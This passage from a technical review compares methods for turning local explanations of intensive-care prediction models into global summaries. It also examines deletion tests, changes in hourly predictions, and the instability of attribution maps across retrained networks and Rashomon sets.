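| 4 | 6.3 | 90 | yes | alarm |
| 5 | 9.1 | 70 | no | alarm |
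| 6 | 4.4 | 124 | no | no alarm |
| 7 | 1.8 | 85 | no | no alarm |
| 8 | 1.1 | 118 | no | no alarm |

Four of the eight patients meet the condition, so coverage is 50%. The model raises an alarm for three of those four, so confidence is 75%. Patient 1 is the exception, perhaps because the model requires a higher lactate when blood pressure is higher. A rule with a separate range for each input can't express that relationship. She may also differ from the original patient in the 814 cells that the rule leaves out.

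Confidence measures only agreement with the model, and a reader has to compare it with how common the class is. The model raises an alarm for half of the patients in the table, so a confidence of 75% is an improvement on 50%. But if a model raises no alarm for 90% of patients, a rule that predicts "no alarm" for nearly everyone has a coverage near 100% and a confidence of about 90%, yet gives a doctor no useful information. PHAR chooses its settings to maximise coverage times confidence, with penalties for a confidence below 50%, a coverage below 1% or more than ten conditions. For a rare outcome such as death, this favours broad rules about the patients who survive.

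Mozolewski and colleagues tested PHAR on 43 public datasets, 35 with one variable and eight with several. Some contain electrocardiograms, but none consists of hospital charts with missing measurements. The main comparison was with Anchor, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018. Anchor searches directly for a short condition that keeps the model's prediction the same with high probability, and needs no scores. On the ten datasets where all three versions ran, the medians were:

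| Source of the rules | Confidence | Coverage | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.88 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| LIME scores | 0.88 | 0.12 | 13.5 |
| SHAP scores | 0.94 | 0.09 | 7.1 |

Mozolewski and colleagues describe the performance as comparable, and the differences in confidence and coverage were not statistically significant. But Anchor's rules were significantly shorter and scored significantly better on the combined measure that PHAR maximises. The figures for the score-based rules may also be somewhat optimistic, because the paper describes a single split into training and test data and appears to use the test data both to choose the settings and to evaluate the rules.

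One example is a heartbeat from ECG200, a dataset of 200 single-variable recordings. The rule from SHAP scores has 14 conditions and the rule from LIME scores has 36, and they have only one time point in common. Both rules have a confidence of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.02. A quarter of the recordings were test data, so each rule covers one heartbeat out of 50, presumably the one it was built to describe, in which case its confidence has to be 1.00. Anchor's rule for the same heartbeat has two conditions, a coverage of 0.20 and a confidence of 0.90, so it held for nine of the ten heartbeats it covered.

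PHAR produces one rule per case, and its experiments suggest that more general rules are hard to produce. One version simplifies each case's rule separately with the lasso, a regression method that drops conditions of little use. The resulting rules had a median confidence of 0.94 and a coverage of 0.12. Another version applies the lasso to all cases at once to find conditions that matter throughout the dataset. Coverage rose to 0.33, but confidence fell to 0.66, and this version produced a rule for only 47% of cases.

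### How noise adds up

Local explanation methods make random errors that don't cancel out over thousands of patients. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) explain why in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. They used Anchor on texts to flag the words that are enough to keep a prediction unchanged. Anchor occasionally flags a common word such as "the" by mistake, and because the word occurs so often, these mistakes add up to a high total. Dividing by the number of occurrences favors rare words instead, since a word that occurs once and is flagged gets a perfect score.

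The same can happen with hospital measurements. Suppose 1,000 patients have 48,000 heart rate readings, and the method flags 2% of the readings by mistake. The same patients have 3,000 lactate results, and the method flags 20% of these because they matter. One patient also had a rare test, and the method flagged its result.

| Input | Measurements | Flags | Share with a flag | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
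| Heart rate | 48,000 | 960 | 2% | 0.28 |
| Lactate | 3,000 | 600 | 20% | 0.72 |
| Rare test | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.001 |

Heart rate has the highest total, and taking the square root, as submodular pick does, wouldn't change the order. The rare test has the highest share. Lactate ranks first only in the last column, which uses the correction of Mor and colleagues.

The correction assumes that a flag is genuine with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise falls on a word at random, in proportion to how often words occur without a flag. If $A^+_j$ is the number of flags for input $j$ and $A^-_j$ the number of its occurrences without one, the estimate is

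$$\tilde q_j = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+_j}{\sum_k A^+_k} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-_j}{\sum_k A^-_k}.$$

Mor and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which makes the score twice the input's share of all flags, minus its share of all unflagged occurrences. Heart rate has 61% of the flags but 95% of the unflagged occurrences, so the subtraction removes most of its score.

They tested the formulas on two collections of tweets and two of product reviews. For reviews that a classifier had labelled as genuine, the square-root formula's top ten words included "it", "the", "to" and "this". The average's top ten included "mouths", "files" and "tipping", while the corrected formula's included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", along with a few common words such as "it". But when they deleted each formula's top 20 words and measured how far the classifier's probability fell, the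 square-root formula did about as well as the corrected one. A deletion test can therefore score a list full of noise about as highly as a list that a person would find useful.

They also tested some of the words by adding a sentence to texts from the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" reduced the classifier's accuracy by 60%, while the same sentence with "usual" in place of "small" reduced it by 8%. This is good evidence that the classifier responds to the word "small" across many texts. To test a clinical model in a similar way, one could raise the lactate values in many patients' records and compare the change in predicted risk with the change produced by altering an input that the summary ranks low.

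The correction may need changes for hospital data because it treats every word as an independent draw. When a heart rate is carried forward, one mistaken flag can become ten flags that are not independent.

### Keeping a few local models

A LIME explanation is a linear formula, so it can also make predictions for other patients. If a few such formulas reproduce the model's predictions for nearly everyone, they can serve as a global explanation.

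Li and colleagues give each formula a territory made up of all patients within a certain distance of the patient it came from. They set a maximum number of formulas and a minimum fidelity, which is the share of patients in each territory for whom the formula and the model agree. An integer-programming solver, which handles optimisation problems with yes/no decisions, then selects the formulas that together cover the most patients.

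Li and colleagues used two health datasets, one for recognising Parkinson's disease and one for classifying the physical activity of elderly people. With more than two classes, their selection reached a fidelity of 90% while covering 40% to 50% of cases, whereas existing global methods reached 70% while covering all cases. These figures are hard to compare because they refer to different sets of cases. Across all cases, the selection reproduces the prediction for only about 40%. The global methods may also have done better than 70% on the cases that the selection covered, since those could be the easier ones.

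ExplainReduce, the method of Seppäläinen and colleagues, does without territories. It first generates a large set of local models, typically 500, with LIME, SHAP or another method. It applies every local model to every case and records the loss $\ell$, which measures how far the local model's prediction is from the complex model's. Then it chooses a small set $S$ of local models, for instance to maximise the coverage

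$$C(S,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\Bigl\{\,j : \min_{i \in S} \ell\bigl(g_i(x_j), \hat y_j\bigr) \le \varepsilon \Bigr\}\Bigr|,$$

where $g_i$ is a local model, $\hat y_j$ is the complex model's prediction for case $j$, $n$ is the number of cases and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss. Other versions minimise the average loss, or balance the two aims.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the software adds one local model at a time, choosing whichever most improves the set. For the coverage version, a classic theorem guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and the experimental results were close to the optimum. The software then assigns each case to the local model in $S$ that fits it best.

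Coverage here means something different from a rule's coverage. A rule's condition determines which patients it covers before anyone runs the model. ExplainReduce counts a case as covered if at least one of the chosen local models comes close to the right answer, and finding out which one requires knowing that answer. Five models that always predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would reach 100% coverage without explaining anything, because every possible risk is within 10 percentage points of one of those predictions.

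Seppäläinen and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests on new cases by using the local model of the most similar training case, so the choice doesn't depend on the answer. In these tests, five local models came about as close to the complex model as all 500 did, and sometimes closer. When they generated artificial data from four groups, each with its own linear formula, ExplainReduce recovered all four formulas and matched most cases to the right one.

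The ExplainReduce evaluation used 12 datasets, six for predicting a number and six for classification, on subjects from air quality to particle physics. All are ordinary tables, and none contains patient data. ExplainReduce matched or beat submodular pick, GLocalX and the method of Li and colleagues in almost every comparison, although GLocalX was slightly better on one dataset. ExplainReduce also took seconds, while GLocalX and the method of Li and colleagues took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

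In a fourth comparison, on census data about income, a single linear formula approximated the complex model better on new cases than even the full set of local models did. The formula was within the error tolerance for only about 60% of the training cases, fewer than the local models covered, but the local models had an advantage there because they were chosen with the answer known.

ExplainReduce's output also lacks the "if" part of a rule. A doctor might receive one formula that relies on lactate and another that relies on consciousness, without being told which patients each applies to. Applying each formula to patients who resemble those for whom it worked would be hard at the bedside, and it is unclear what resemblance means in an hourly grid of 816 cells.

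### Merging trends and peaks

All the methods so far treat lactate at hour 40 and lactate at hour 41 as unrelated inputs. L2GTX, which Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, developed for time series, describes a model's behaviour in terms of events such as a rise or a peak. It has five steps:

1. For each series in a sample, an earlier method called LOMATCE makes altered copies and finds all rises, falls, peaks and troughs in them. It groups similar events into clusters and counts the events from each cluster in each copy. A linear formula then predicts the model's output from these counts, and its coefficients are the importance scores.
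2. L2GTX merges similar clusters of the same type across series. The user sets how different two clusters may be and still merge.
3. It calculates the importance of each merged cluster with the square-root formula from submodular pick.
4. It selects a limited number of series that together contain the most important clusters, again much as submodular pick does.
5. It pools the events from the selected series and reports their average timing with a standard deviation, together with the duration of rises and falls and the height of peaks and troughs.

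The result for each class is a short list with entries such as "a rise that starts at step 30 ± 4 and lasts 6 ± 2 steps". This is easier to understand than a list of important time points because it describes what the signal does. But averages can describe events that never happened. If half of the peaks in a merged cluster occur at step 10 and half at step 40, the summary places them at step 25 ± 15, although no peak occurred near step 25. This becomes more likely as the user merges more clusters.

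Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX with two kinds of neural network on six single-variable datasets. The only medical one is ECG200, where the task is to distinguish normal heartbeats from those of a heart attack. The other five contain hand movements, coffee spectra, engine noise (two datasets) and artificial curves.

Their measure of "global faithfulness" is the average $R^2$ of the local formulas from the first step, over the selected series. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the model's output that a formula accounts for. The average was about 0.78 to 0.83 for ECG200 and fell as low as 0.50 for the artificial curves. It hardly changed when they merged more clusters, which they take as evidence that merging preserves faithfulness. However, merging can affect this average only by changing which series the software selects. The average would be the same if the fifth step reported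 the wrong time for every event, so it doesn't show that the final summary is true of the model.

The paper does not compare its method with another global method, but it does compare the summaries for the two networks, which were almost equally accurate. For the coffee data, both summaries emphasised the same part of the spectrum but differed in the types of event they ranked highest. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the networks, and some may be noise from the sampling and clustering.

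L2GTX doesn't yet handle series with several variables, which Mekonnen and colleagues leave to future work, so it can't express a combination such as rising lactate with falling blood pressure. Sparse measurements would also be an obstacle. When each lactate value is carried forward until the next result, every rise starts when a new result arrives, so the summary would partly describe when staff took blood.

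### Choosing which cases to show

INSIGHTS returns to the idea of showing a few well-chosen cases, this time for models that forecast a signal. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, cut each series into short windows and score every window with "utility functions" that express what a user considers important. The three default functions give high scores to steep trends, to values outside a normal range and to sudden changes of direction. The first is

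$$U = w_h \max(Y, 0)^2 + w_\ell \max(-Y, 0)^2,$$

where $Y$ is the slope of the signal in the window, and the weights $w_h$ and $w_\ell$ set how much rises and falls matter. For blood pressure, a clinician who worries more about sudden drops could choose a larger $w_\ell$.

For each function in turn, the software takes the windows with the highest scores as candidates and adds the one that differs most from the windows already in the summary. It measures the difference with dynamic time warping, which stretches and shifts two curves to align them before comparing them, so that the same surge an hour later doesn't count as a new kind of event. The user sees the selected windows with the model's forecasts drawn over the actual values.

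INSIGHTS uses no attribution scores. Eini Porat and colleagues intend it as a first stage, after which SHAP or LIME can explain the selected windows. Its default functions depend only on the recorded signal, so two models of the same data would get the same windows. This makes the models easy to compare, but the selection may miss cases where one model behaves strangely while the signal looks ordinary.

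In the first test, Eini Porat and colleagues used 1,000 artificial series with four types of event. With six windows, INSIGHTS showed all four types, while ProtoDash, a general method for choosing representative examples, showed three and a random selection showed one. With ten windows, ProtoDash also showed all four. The test suited INSIGHTS because the events were gradual changes, surges and values out of bounds, which its utility functions are designed to detect. On 120 overnight brain recordings, INSIGHTS found 80% of the event types, while ProtoDash ran out of memory on a server with 500 GB.

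Using data from eICU, a multi-hospital database, Eini Porat and colleagues also showed three intensive-care clinicians summaries of a heart rate forecasting model. The clinicians noticed more kinds of behaviour with INSIGHTS than with ProtoDash. A handful of cases led one of them to suspect a general flaw, that the model relied too much on the last three time steps, which was consistent with how the model worked. The plots included other vital signs as context, but the default functions score one variable at a time.

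In a larger study, 103 people, mostly students, saw six examples of a stock price model and then tried to pick its forecasts from three options. The INSIGHTS group was right 77% of the time and the ProtoDash group 68%, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

### Taking rules straight from the model

A decision tree is already a set of if-then rules, one for each path from the top of the tree to an endpoint. Many clinical risk models are ensembles that add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Finding the rules in these models doesn't require local explanations, but there are far too many rules to read. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives the example of 500 trees with six levels of questions, which contain 32,000 rules.

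Their method selects a few of these rules and may also shorten them. If a path runs through "lactate above 4", "blood pressure below 90" and "age above 70", the method can stop after the second condition. Earlier methods such as RuleFit had to keep or discard the whole path. The selection solves

$$\min_{z,\,w}\ \frac{1}{2}\Bigl\|\,y - \sum_i w_i M_i \Bigr\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_i w_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i z_i \le K.$$

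Here $y$ contains the actual outcomes, and $i$ indexes the points in the trees where a rule could end. $M_i$ contains the rule's prediction for each case that meets its condition and zero for every other case. The weight $w_i$ can be nonzero only if $z_i = 1$, which means that the rule is selected. The coefficients $a_i$ are normally 1, so $K$ is the maximum number of rules, but a user who prefers short rules can set each coefficient to the number of conditions in the rule. A further constraint prevents the method from selecting both a rule and a longer version of it from the same path. The term with $\gamma$ keeps the weights small.

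Liu and colleagues demonstrate this by predicting household income from a survey of 4,000 Americans. The ensemble with 32,000 rules had an $R^2$ of 0.55 on new data, compared with 0.50 for a selection of ten rules and 0.28 for a single small tree with four rules. On another dataset, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and very little after that, so a user can see how many rules are worth reading. Liu and colleagues also present the selected rules as a scorecard, similar to the scoring systems that doctors already use.

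These ten rules may not explain the ensemble faithfully, because the method fits them to the actual outcomes rather than to the ensemble's predictions. An $R^2$ of 0.50 means that the rules predict income well, but the ensemble could still give quite different predictions for particular people. This may not matter if a hospital replaces the ensemble with the rules, but it matters a great deal if the hospital keeps the ensemble and uses the rules only to explain it. To explain the ensemble, the method could fit the rules to the ensemble's predictions instead of $y$, but its accuracy figures would then no longer apply.

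Starting from local explanations seems to gain little when the model is a tree ensemble. The trees already contain rules, with thresholds that the model uses, and taking them directly avoids the errors of SHAP or LIME. In contrast, the limits of PHAR's intervals can depend on how far the software varied a patient's values.

Recurrent networks and transformers contain no such rules, so the case for local explanations is stronger for them. But Anchor can query a network directly, and in the PHAR experiments it found much shorter rules than the versions that started from scores. Mozolewski and colleagues argue that Anchor is slow on long series, which is a practical reason to use scores. However, none of their three methods was fast enough to run on every dataset. LIME and SHAP each produced rules for 60% to 70% of the datasets, and Anchor for 58%.

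Local explanations should help most when a model treats different groups of patients differently, as in the artificial data with four formulas, because a few local linear formulas can describe such a model when a single one can't. A short decision tree fitted directly to the model's predictions might also separate the groups, and would supply the conditions that ExplainReduce lacks. Seppäläinen and colleagues did not include such a tree in their comparison.

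Another advantage of summaries built from individual cases is that each part can be traced to a real patient. A doctor who doubts a rule about lactate can open the chart it came from. To test whether such summaries are also more faithful, researchers could produce two sets of ten rules for one neural network trained on intensive-care data, one set from local explanations and the other fitted directly to the network's predictions. They could then compare how often each set agrees with the network on new patients, including those no rule covers.

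## Experiments on intensive-care models: deletion tests and retraining

The attribution maps of an intensive-care network are worth checking for faithfulness before anyone combines them. Researchers usually do this with deletion tests, which have two common measures.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability for patient $x$, and let $R$ be the inputs with the highest scores, for instance the top 10%. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when software deletes $R$. Sufficiency is the drop when software deletes everything except $R$:

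$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R).$$

High comprehensiveness is good. Despite the name, low sufficiency is also good, because a small drop means the inputs in $R$ were enough on their own.

Suppose the 71-year-old woman's predicted risk of 38% falls to 15% when her ten highest-scoring cells are removed, and to 33% when only those ten are kept. Comprehensiveness is then 23 percentage points and sufficiency is 5. The two measures can disagree. For example, a model might predict a high risk if lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and a patient might have both. A map that marks only lactate then has a perfect sufficiency of zero, but its comprehensiveness is also zero, because the low blood pressure keeps the predicted risk high after the lactate values are removed.

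Fan and colleagues ran both tests on networks trained on MIMIC-IV to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) from diagnosis codes and laboratory results. For each task they trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and a StageNet with an added attention layer. In each of the nine combinations of task and network, they explained about 1,000 randomly chosen cases with every applicable method, and also with random scores. They ranked the results by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). For the woman above, this would be 0.23 × 0.95, or about 0.22.

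| Method | Beat random scores | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention needs attention layers, so it applies to only six of the nine combinations. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity for the actual input with its activity for a baseline input and passes the differences back layer by layer. GIM adjusts the gradients because attention layers can compensate for a disturbed input and so hide its influence. GIM did well in earlier work on language models but showed no advantage here.

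LIME, GIM and DeepLIFT each lost to random scores at least twice, so there is little reason to build rules from their scores on such networks without testing them first. Integrated Gradients and SHAP passed every time. However, the table shows only how often each method won, not by how much, and the nine combinations are not independent because they share one hospital's records. LIME also had only 200 altered copies per case, too few to estimate every weight in a record with several hundred inputs, so this setting may explain part of its poor result.

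The quality of the networks also matters. The transformer predicted length of stay correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 59% for StageNet, and Fan and colleagues name this as the one combination of network and task where gradient-weighted attention fell behind. On ketoacidosis, all three networks were more than 99% accurate, but only because the condition is so rare. Their F1 scores were between 0.06 and 0.17, so even a map that is faithful to such a network can be a poor source of medical rules.

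Explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP, 64 with LIME, roughly 43 with Integrated Gradients and roughly three with gradient-weighted attention. Fan and colleagues call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for such tasks. That seems too strong for a one-off audit, since ten machines could finish the SHAP calculation in 30 hours. But a research group with one machine will usually explain only a sample of patients, as Fan and colleagues did.

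A sample of 1,000 patients is large enough for a bar chart of average scores but too small for studying rare patterns. A rule that covers 1% of patients would apply to 1,378 people in the whole population but only about 10 in the sample, which is too few to estimate a threshold.

### Predictions that change every hour

The networks in that comparison make one prediction per case, whereas a bedside monitor updates its prediction as new measurements arrive. Yadav and Subbian, whose maps changed so much within five minutes, found another fault when they applied 14 attribution methods to a model that updates its predictions this way. Methods that blank out or shuffle inputs often gave scores to measurements taken after the prediction.

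Their transformer was causal, meaning that it blocks all information from later time steps. Changing a later measurement cannot alter an earlier prediction, so the correct score for that measurement is zero, and any nonzero score must come from the explanation procedure. Any causal model can easily be checked for this by computing a map for the prediction at hour 20 and seeing whether the scores for hours 21 to 48 are zero. Yadav and Subbian also tried RETAIN, a recurrent network with built-in attention. It gave nearly all variables high importance once circulatory failure had begun and much less before, so its map is of little use for finding early warning signs.

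They recommend methods that learn which parts of a record to hide. DynaMask and ExtremalMask search for a grid of weights that hides much of the record while preserving the prediction, and they penalise weights that change abruptly over time. For the two patients in the study, these methods produced smooth maps with high scores shortly before the failure. The smoothness is weak evidence of faithfulness because the methods optimise for it directly, so even a network that reacts abruptly to a single reading would get a smooth map. A follow-up paper, *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025), added an estimate of uncertainty to each score so that users can favour cells with a high score and low uncertainty.

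Another approach is to explain why a prediction changed. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeltaSHAP* that a 40% risk of sepsis can mean a patient is improving or deteriorating, depending on whether the earlier risk was 70% or 10%. Their method compares the current prediction with the one the model would make if the previous values were carried forward in place of the newest results. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference among the new results.

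Suppose the woman's new lactate and blood pressure results arrive at hour 40 and her predicted risk is 38%. It would be 20% with both old values carried forward, 30% with only the new lactate, and 24% with only the new blood pressure. Lactate adds 10 points if revealed first and 14 if revealed second, so its score is the average, 12 points. Blood pressure's score, calculated the same way, is 6 points, and together they account for the 18-point change. These scores suit rules about events, such as "when a new lactate result is higher than the last one, predicted risk rises".

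DeltaSHAP was faster than all eight methods in the comparison because it divides credit among only a handful of new results instead of 816 cells. Kim and colleagues tested it on a recurrent network that predicts deterioration within 24 hours from MIMIC-III records. When they deleted the quarter of new results that DeltaSHAP scored as most important, the predictions moved 62% more than when they used the next best method's scores. The test favours DeltaSHAP, though, because it replaces each deleted result with the previous value, and DeltaSHAP calculates its scores by making the same replacement. Integrated Gradients and FIT did slightly better on a different measure, the fall in the network's AUC.

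DeltaSHAP assigns no attribution to older measurements, even if their effect is delayed. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the idea to the whole record. Its software treats the difference between two predictions as the output of a single model, which any attribution method can explain. If the method is complete and linear and keeps its baseline fixed, one can instead subtract the earlier attribution map from the later one.

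The change in the prediction then has three parts. Suppose a model always uses the last 48 hours and its prediction rises by 8 points in an hour. New measurements might contribute +5 points, older measurements whose scores have changed +6, and measurements that have dropped out of the window −3. A patient's predicted risk can therefore fall just because an alarming result is now 49 hours old, even if the newest results show no improvement.

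Kim and colleagues also propose SWING, a version of Integrated Gradients whose baseline is the patient's own record one step earlier. They compared it with 14 existing methods on MIMIC-III, again with a recurrent network. They deleted the 50 most important points one after another and added up the sizes of all the changes in the output, so that a deletion that raises the risk could not cancel one that lowers it. Then they did the same with the 50 least important points. Some of the results, multiplied by 1,000, were:

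| Method | Change from deleting the 50 most important points | Change from deleting the 50 least important points |
|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.9 | 17.8 |
| WinIT | 19.6 | 29.2 |
| ExtremalMask | 16.7 | 29.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.4 | 33.6 |
| DynaMask | 11.7 | 53.1 |
| FIT | 3.4 | 35.5 |
| LIME | 2.3 | 32.5 |

DynaMask has the worst result of all 15 methods in the right-hand column, which weakens the argument for learned masks based on their smooth maps. More strangely, for every method except SWING, deleting the "least important" points changed the output more than deleting the "most important" ones, which, taken literally, means that these methods' rankings would be more accurate if reversed.

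### What a deletion does to the record

A more likely explanation is that the scores and the test use different baselines. In this test, deleting a value means replacing it with the previous one. Suppose a patient's lactate was 6 at hour 39 and returned to the baseline value at hour 40. Integrated Gradients gives hour 40 a score of zero because the value equals the baseline, but deleting it puts the 6 back, and the prediction jumps. In another patient, lactate has been 6 for ten hours. All ten cells may have high scores, but deleting any one of them replaces a 6 with a 6 and changes nothing. Integrated Gradients explains why the prediction differs from the baseline, while the test measures the effect of changes since the previous step. SWING's scores also measure the effect of those changes, so its lead is partly due to how the test defines deletion.

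Other replacements make the test worse in a different way. Kim and colleagues judged SWING's maps for one network with three kinds of replacement. They also measured how unnatural the altered records were, using the error of a separate model trained to generate realistic values:

| Replacement for a deleted value | Change in the output (× 1,000) | Unnaturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.1 | 0.84 |
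| Average value | 14.9 | 0.22 |
| Previous value | 13.0 | 0.09 |

The same kind of map looks about twice as faithful when deleted values are replaced with zeros as when they are replaced with previous values. Much of the extra change in the network's output probably comes from records unlike any in its training data, such as one in which a patient's heart rate drops to zero for an hour and then recovers. So a large change after a deletion can mean that the network relied on the value, or only that the deletion produced an unrealistic record.

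This also affects the comparison by Fan and colleagues. Sufficiency is affected more than their other measure because it requires deleting most of the record. Their random scores help somewhat, since random deletions also produce odd records, and a method that beats them must be finding something. But it may be finding the cells whose removal most distorts the shape of the record. One could retrain the network without the deleted inputs, as Sood and Craven did, but that tests whether the remaining inputs are enough for a new network. A simpler precaution is to repeat the test with several replacements for the deleted inputs and trust only the differences between methods that appear with all of them.

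### Training the same network again

Even a perfect deletion test would concern only one trained network. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) tested whether explanations stay the same after retraining. They trained 1,000 versions of a recurrent network with attention, each from different random starting values, to predict death in one task and the severity of a patient's condition in another. For the same patient, the attention scores differed substantially between versions, and plots of the weights showed no consistent focus on the same variables at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention weights are unreliable explanations for clinical decisions.

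Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, used two measures of such disagreement. The first is relative entropy, which compares two whole sets of weights:

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_{i} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the weights that two networks give to input $i$. It is zero if the networks agree completely. If one network spreads its attention over three hours as 70%, 20% and 10%, and the other as 10%, 20% and 70%, it is 1.17.

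The other measure, Jaccard distance, compares only the lists of top inputs. It is the share of all listed inputs that appear on only one list. If two networks' lists of the ten most important hours have five in common, they contain 15 different hours, and the distance is 10/15, or 67%. Two random lists of ten hours out of 48 would share about two, for a distance of nearly 90%.

Madhyastha and Jain trained ten versions of each of their networks on text. Two of the tasks used hospital notes from MIMIC-III, and the diabetes task had some of the least stable attention weights. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between versions. Plain gradients and LIME showed the same instability as attention.

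*Signal or noise?* reports similar results for electrocardiograms, comparing attribution maps from networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. The average correlation between maps was 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and 0.29 for Guided GradCAM, which combines gradients with activity in a late layer of the network. A high correlation alone does not make a method good, because software that ignored the network and marked every tall spike would reach a correlation of 1. Descriptions that do not use per-patient scores can vary too. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) repeated the learning of concepts on an unchanged network and found only moderate agreement on when the concepts were active.

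Summarizing the scores would remove some of this disagreement. If two networks differ only in whether they use a lactate result at hour 40 or its copy at hour 44, adding up the scores over time gives lactate the same total in both. The study of 1,000 networks compared scores for individual patients, so it does not show how much a bar chart for the whole population would change.

An older experiment suggests that retraining can also change what a network relies on in general. In 2020, researchers studied a recurrent network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in training. The versions performed almost equally well on ordinary test data, scoring between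 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

The researchers then moved all of a patient's measurements in the test records to a different time of day. In a second test, they also removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on kidney injury. These changes affect what the records show about staff routines more than what they show about physiology. Staff measure most patients' creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in a routine morning panel, but they order extra tests at other times for patients who need closer monitoring.

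As a group, the networks did worse on the altered records, and the gaps between them grew. Shifting the time of day changed one network's predictions far more than those of another network that differed only in its seed. When the alterations pushed predictions across the alarm threshold, they mostly did so for different patients and times in the two networks. A version trained without time stamps was just as accurate on ordinary data, so the task did not require the time of day.

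The researchers called this *underspecification*. Many equally good networks are consistent with the training data and the accuracy target, and the seed determines which one training produces. A rule such as "if staff measure creatinine at night, predicted risk is high" could therefore be true of one network and nearly false of another trained with a different seed. Adding up scores over neighbouring hours does not solve this problem, because the networks differ in how they use a whole type of information. Because hospitals have different routines, the seed can also affect how well a network works at another hospital.

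### Two findings about attention

Fan and colleagues recommend attention as an efficient source of faithful explanations, while Yadav and Subbian call it unreliable. The two studies measured different things:

| | Effect of deletions within one network | Agreement between retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | not among the six methods of Fan and colleagues | inconsistent (Yadav and Subbian) |
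| Attention weighted by gradients | best where it applied (Fan and colleagues) | not tested by either study |

The gradients lower the score of an hour that has a large attention weight but no effect on the prediction, which can explain why gradient-weighted attention does well in deletion tests. But if two networks use different copies of the same lactate result, their gradient-weighted attention maps should still differ. Plain gradients varied between seeds in the experiments of Madhyastha and Jain, so gradient-weighted attention probably varies too, but someone would have to retrain the networks of Fan and colleagues to find out.

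Earlier work on clinical text fits this reading. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found that attention made recurrent networks substantially more accurate in five tasks, but that the evidence did not justify treating the raw weights as explanations. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply to *Attention is not Explanation*, added a useful control by comparing ordinary networks with networks forced to give every position the same weight, including on two MIMIC-III tasks. If the forced version predicts just as well, the task does not require learned weights, and there is little point in debating what they explain.

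A hospital can use gradient-weighted attention to investigate why its current network raised an alarm, provided that the method passes a deletion test on that network. The resulting attribution map is a poor basis for a claim about what "deep learning" has found in intensive-care data, because that claim also covers networks trained with different random seeds.

### Summarising many good models

For the broader claim, one can study many equally accurate models together. A *Rashomon set*, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains all models of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that research teams examining only one model each can identify different variables as important from the same data.

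The simplest summary is the range of a feature's importance across all the good models, such as 2 to 9 points for lactate. A lower end well above zero would be strong evidence that lactate matters, because it would mean that every good model of this type relies on it. However, *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that both the range and the number of good models can change considerably when one draws a new random sample from the same patients.

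That paper's remedy is to vary the data and the model together. The software draws many random samples of patients with replacement, finds the good models for each sample, and calculates each variable's importance in each model. Pooling the results gives a distribution for each variable, which an analyst can summarize by its average, its interquartile range or the probability that the importance exceeds some level. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists this distribution alongside the range and a cloud of points that shows how one variable's importance rises in models where another's falls. For two interchangeable lactate cells, the cloud would lie along a falling line, a relationship that two separate ranges would not show.

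All this is practical for small decision trees, because software can list every good one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The single tree's ranking had a τ of −0.22 with the 10,000-tree ranking on the "bank" dataset and 0.71 on "diabetes". The 100-tree ranking had 0.64 and 0.89. So one tree's ranking can be badly misleading, while the ranking from 100 is often reasonably close to the ranking from 10,000.

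Nobody can list all the good recurrent networks, so the practical substitute is to retrain with different seeds and average. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging each input's mean absolute SHAP value over at least 25 models, which in its experiments made the order of two inputs flip in fewer than 1% of cases. It also gives a formula for the number of models needed to separate two particular inputs:

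$$M_{\min} = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

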